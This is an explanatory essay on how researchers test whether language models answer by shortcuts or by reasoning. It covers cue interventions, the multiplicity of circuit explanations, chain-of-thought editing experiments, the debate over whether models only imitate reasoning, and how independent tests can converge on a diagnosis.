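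Nobody could build the full machine. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences per conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. But the size matters when diagnosing a real model, because it rules out a complete table of replies.

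Smaller tables are feasible, though. A thousand rivers form 499,500 pairs, and a table with an entry for each pair would give the same answers as a rule that compares 1,000 stored lengths. Asking about pairs missing from the training data would reveal whether the model uses a table, as Chan and colleagues' experiment with countries did. But this test would not distinguish a model that compares lengths from one that compares another score that ranks the rivers in the same order.

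Testing can still put an upper bound on how often a hidden rule fails. A model that fails a share p of questions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n random ones. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a model that answers 1,000 random questions correctly probably fails fewer than 0.3% of questions like them. This bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues' network, for example, would have passed any number of tests that kept the stars and moons in their usual corners.

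### Finding one cue and excluding them all

To show that a cue affects a model's answers, an experimenter can change only that cue. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) explains that this is better than looking for correlations because different causal structures can produce the same observations but respond differently to intervention. For example, when a model compares river lengths, its choices would correlate with fame whether it relied on fame or on length. Training the model on extra text that mentions a short river often, without giving its length, should change its choices only if it relies on fame.

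No single experiment can show that a model uses no cues. Lehmann and colleagues measured order, fame and co-occurrence, but a model unaffected by these might still respond to how many countries a river crosses. Some cues can also matter only in combination, for example if a model picks the first river only when both rivers are obscure. Twenty yes-or-no cues have more than a million combinations, so researchers can't test them all. Even the choices-only test detects only the cues that one model can extract.

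In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain their answers either. The discussion includes a cautionary example of a horse that seemed to calculate but was responding to a cue. Pfungst identified the cue through experiments, but he could not have determined from those experiments whether another horse was using a different one.

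### When following a cue is sensible

Showing that a cue affects the answer doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. An option's position may only have broken a tie, and a model that weighed all its evidence correctly would sometimes choose the more famous option even when its own numbers favored the other.

In Lehmann and colleagues' data, the longer river was the more famous one in 61% of pairs. Suppose that a model's numbers rank a certain kind of pair correctly 55% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated to fame. When the numbers and fame disagree, the chance that fame is right is

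(0.61 × 0.45) / (0.61 × 0.45 + 0.39 × 0.55) = 56%

The model should therefore pick the more famous river. Lehmann and colleagues' method would classify that choice as one that only the cues predicted, although it was the best guess available. If the model's numbers were right 70% of the time instead, fame would be right in only 40% of the disagreements, and the model should follow its numbers.

Chemical elements can help separate sensible guessing from a fixed habit, because the element with the larger atomic number was the more famous one in only 24% of pairs. A model that uses fame as evidence should lean towards the less famous element, while a model that always links fame with size would pick the more famous one. Another test is to put the true lengths or atomic numbers in the prompt, since a model that was guessing sensibly should then stop using fame.

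### Several explanations of one network

Looking inside the model can rule out some of these alternatives, but it has its own problems. Attribution graphs leave part of the computation in error nodes, probes can read information that the model doesn't use, and the supposed moral features turned out to respond mainly to the word "morally". Even a complete record of a network's activity may fit more than one explanation.

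Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The researchers looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as sets of logic gates, an average of about 536 each.

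They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They counted a match only if it correctly predicted the effect of every internal change. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so the standard tests couldn't determine which algorithm the network used or where it was. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one answer.

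As the toy networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, but nobody knows whether that offsets the effect of their size. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

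In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer from real, though small, language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits extracted with rare words looked different from those extracted with common words, but each kind also worked on the other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Different circuits can therefore be partial descriptions of the same computation.

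The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one signal and give a memorised answer after another. Using the method, they found different circuits for the two rules, and the circuits did different things. This result is encouraging because copying from the prompt differs from reciting from memory much as reasoning differs from recall.

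The XOR result is also less of a problem for a diagnosis of shortcuts than it first appears. The rival explanations of the XOR network all predict the same output for every possible pair of inputs, so behaviour can't separate them, but in some pairs of rivers the more famous one is shorter, and researchers can test the model on those pairs. Having several explanations is a bigger problem when they all predict the same answer to every question, or when researchers extract a circuit using only questions in which the more famous river is also the longer one.

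Researchers' choices can also affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven parts of the analysis in defensible ways and found that circuit-level evidence was not robust to these changes. Patching can also mislead by changing a direction that affects the answer only when someone intervenes on it. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes that papers making causal claims state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

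### When the test changes the mechanism

An intervention can also change how the model works. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University studied this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), using GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on sums of two three-digit numbers. The model adds the second number one part at a time. For 111 + 435, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546.

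The researchers changed one number in the text and checked what the model wrote next. For example, if they changed 511 to 611, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Across five steps and 256 sums, the model's answer matched the edit only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the edited number about half the time and otherwise gave the original. The usual conclusion would be that the written steps often don't matter.

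The researchers let the model continue freely after an edit and read 60 of the continuations. In 44, the model identified the error and corrected it. In two, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In the other 14, it reached the right answer by inventing an extra step or ignoring what it had written. Those 14 visibly justify an answer, but the 44 corrections are ambiguous. The model may have checked the step, or it may already have had the final answer and detected that the text was leading to a different one.

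Kang and colleagues suspected that the model normally uses the written numbers but stops trusting one that looks wrong. To test this, they controlled which earlier tokens each attention head drew on while the model processed an edited step. They took the attention patterns from other sums and held them fixed:

| Attention while the model reads the edited step | Answer matches the edit |
|---|---|
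| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited sums | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from edited sums | 14.7% |

When attention was held to its normal pattern, the model usually followed the edited number. The last row shows that holding attention fixed doesn't produce this effect by itself. In the simple test, the model seems to have detected the edit and drawn its information from elsewhere, so that test greatly underestimated how much the model relied on that step.

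Patching at different layers gave similar results. Changing the activations in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the edited answer, while earlier and later changes mostly left the original answer unchanged. The researchers suggest that the early layers detect the error in time for the model to avoid it, and that the answer is already determined by the late layers.

The 73.3% figure doesn't measure ordinary behaviour either, because an edited number is never combined with attention from an unedited sum when the model runs normally. The experiment supports the idea that the model usually relies on the written step, but it uses another intervention, which might have its own side effects.

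The sums were also easy enough for the model to do without writing anything down. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered single steps in chains of thought from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models followed the altered steps more on tasks that were harder for them. Jia and Mu conclude that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks. The Brown experiment suggests that models may instead detect and avoid the altered step more easily on those tasks, in which case the unaltered step might still have mattered.

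### A spectrum instead of two processes

The two diagnoses may be hard to verify partly because they aren't cleanly separate. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on how much earlier text it needs to predict the next token. A model that has written "2x + 13 = 33" can finish solving the equation from that line alone, which is step-by-step reasoning. If it has written only "add 5 to both sides" and "divide by 2", it has to use the whole history, and its predictions become more like pattern recognition.

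Nadgir and colleagues explain why short dependence makes reasoning easier to learn. Suppose a solution has ten stages with three possible states at each. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible solutions but only 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 transitions from one stage to the next. A model that has learned those 81 transitions can combine them into solutions it has never seen. They prove that, if E is the number of transitions, covering all but a share ε of the solutions takes at most E/ε random examples on average. Covering 95% of the 59,049 solutions therefore takes at most 81/0.05 = 1,620 examples on average.

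They then trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve equations. A version that wrote out the current equation after every step got 97.3% right. A version that wrote only the operations got 58.7%, hardly better than one that gave the answer immediately (56.4%). The operations-only version also got some right answers from wrong steps, which the version that wrote every equation never did.

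The version that wrote every equation was more accurate but also more fragile than the version that wrote only operations. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which the model could undo later. When they did this 30% of the time, the first version gave 190 correct answers and the second gave 428. A robustness test would have favoured the second version, even though it reasoned less faithfully. Brittleness is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut. Human errors suggest the same, since people also make mistakes when irrelevant details change.

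Larger models seem to work partly in this local way. When Qwen3-14B had access to only the question and its 70 most recent tokens, it kept about three-quarters of its usual accuracy on school maths problems, although its correct solutions were normally at least 992 tokens long. With 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved none of the problems.

The spectrum describes how much text a model uses, but not whether that text is relevant to the answer. A model that writes "the Danube is more famous, so it is longer" needs only that line to reach its conclusion, so it would count as reasoning step by step. A model choosing among 160 options has to use a lot of text even if it compares them perfectly. The theory blurs the line between recognising patterns and following steps, but it doesn't change the difference between judging by fame and judging by length.

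### The case that it is all imitation

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to reason. They focus on inference to the best explanation, in which a reasoner thinks of several explanations, compares them and picks the one that best accounts for the evidence. If somebody asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and conclude that the battery is most likely. Floridi and colleagues say that the model hasn't weighed these explanations, but has learned from human writing that people list causes and then name the most likely one.

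The paper argues that a model works by learned probabilities over tokens, has no contact with the world, and can't check whether an explanation is true. It also argues that models fail when a familiar problem has an unfamiliar twist. When models outperform people, the paper suggests, the models may have seen many similar examples in training.

The claim about probabilities describes what a model was trained to produce, which doesn't determine how the model produces it, as Millière and Buckner point out. Lack of contact with the world limits what a model can check, but it doesn't rule out comparison, since a doctor can compare two diagnoses from a case file without meeting the patient. The claim that models fail on unfamiliar twists is testable, and GPT-6 Astra's success on altered versions of known physics calculations has weakened it. Similar training examples could still have helped, but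 if every success counts as imitation and every failure as a lack of reasoning, no result could count against the theory.

The best reply is that models are built from learned patterns, but that this does not settle whether they can reason. A child who has memorised the sums of single digits and learned to carry can add numbers that nobody has added before. Block himself wrote that if people gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not its programmers'. His toaster-like machine was different because its programmers had written each reply. Nadgir and colleagues show that training to predict the next token can produce a model that combines learned steps into new solutions.

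Floridi and colleagues come close to accepting this. They write that models can recombine known pieces in new ways and that models' abilities lie on a continuum, but they prefer to call the process statistical inference. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "reasoning". If reasoning requires understanding or experience of the world, the tests described here can't show whether models reason.

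Researchers can still test whether a model compares explanations. Suppose a driver asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, then adds that the headlights are bright and the engine turns over at its normal speed. These details make a weak battery less likely, so a model that weighs the evidence should suggest another cause, such as a fuel problem. A model that only repeats the usual advice about cold mornings would still give the battery as the cause.

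### When independent tests agree

Several imperfect tests can support a diagnosis better than one, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers can more easily establish whether different methods agree than whether any of them is correct. A hypothetical model that correctly chooses the longer river might be using any of five rules, based on order, fame, memorised pairs, general size or length.

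1. Researchers swap the names, and the model keeps its choices. It isn't choosing by order.
2. They use pairs in which the shorter river is more famous, and the model picks the longer one in 190 of 200. Fame can't be its main rule.
3. They make up rivers and describe them in the prompt, giving the shorter river the larger drainage basin and flow. The model picks the longer one, so it can't be reciting memorised pairs or using general size for these rivers.
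4. They return to real rivers and change the activations that carry one river's length, after checking that the model's answers about its basin and flow stay the same. The choice changes when the new length crosses that of the other river, and not before.

The last test connects the result for made-up rivers to lengths the model recalls. The test might have activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but that wouldn't explain the earlier results. A rule that compares lengths explains all four results. Another rule could explain them only if it gave the same answers on the conflicting pairs, used the lengths in the prompt and responded to the same internal change.

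Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that a model that compares river lengths passes each of three tests 90% of the time, and a model that uses a shortcut passes each 30% of the time. Passing one test triples the odds that the model compares lengths. If the tests' errors are independent, passing all three multiplies the odds by 27, which raises a probability of 50% to 96%. But if the same flaw lets a shortcut pass all three, for example because the longer river also has the longer name in every pair, passing them all may be no stronger evidence than passing one, which raises the probability only to 75%.

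| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to familiar questions | The model can produce the answers | How it produces them | Recall, or a cue that matches the answer |
| Success from the options alone | The options contain usable information | That the model relies on it when it sees the question | The model uses the question when it can |
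| Same choice after reordering | Order didn't decide these choices | That the model compared the options | Fame or another cue that moves with the option |
| Choice changes with a cue | The cue affects the answer | That the model ignored the facts | A tie-break, or a sensible guess |
| Correct answers to new problems | The model didn't recall the finished answers | Which method it used | Adapting a memorised method |
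| A probe reads the right information | The information is present | That the model uses it | The answer comes from something else |
| Patching changes the answer | The activations can affect the answer | That they normally do | A pathway that the patch switched on |
| An attribution graph | A possible route to the answer, which interventions can test | That it is the only route | Another circuit, or computation hidden in the error nodes |
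| Editing a written step changes the answer | The model can use that step | That it uses the step as the text suggests | The edit works as a cue |
| Editing a written step changes nothing | The model can reach the answer without the edited step | That the original step was unused | The model detected the edit and avoided it |
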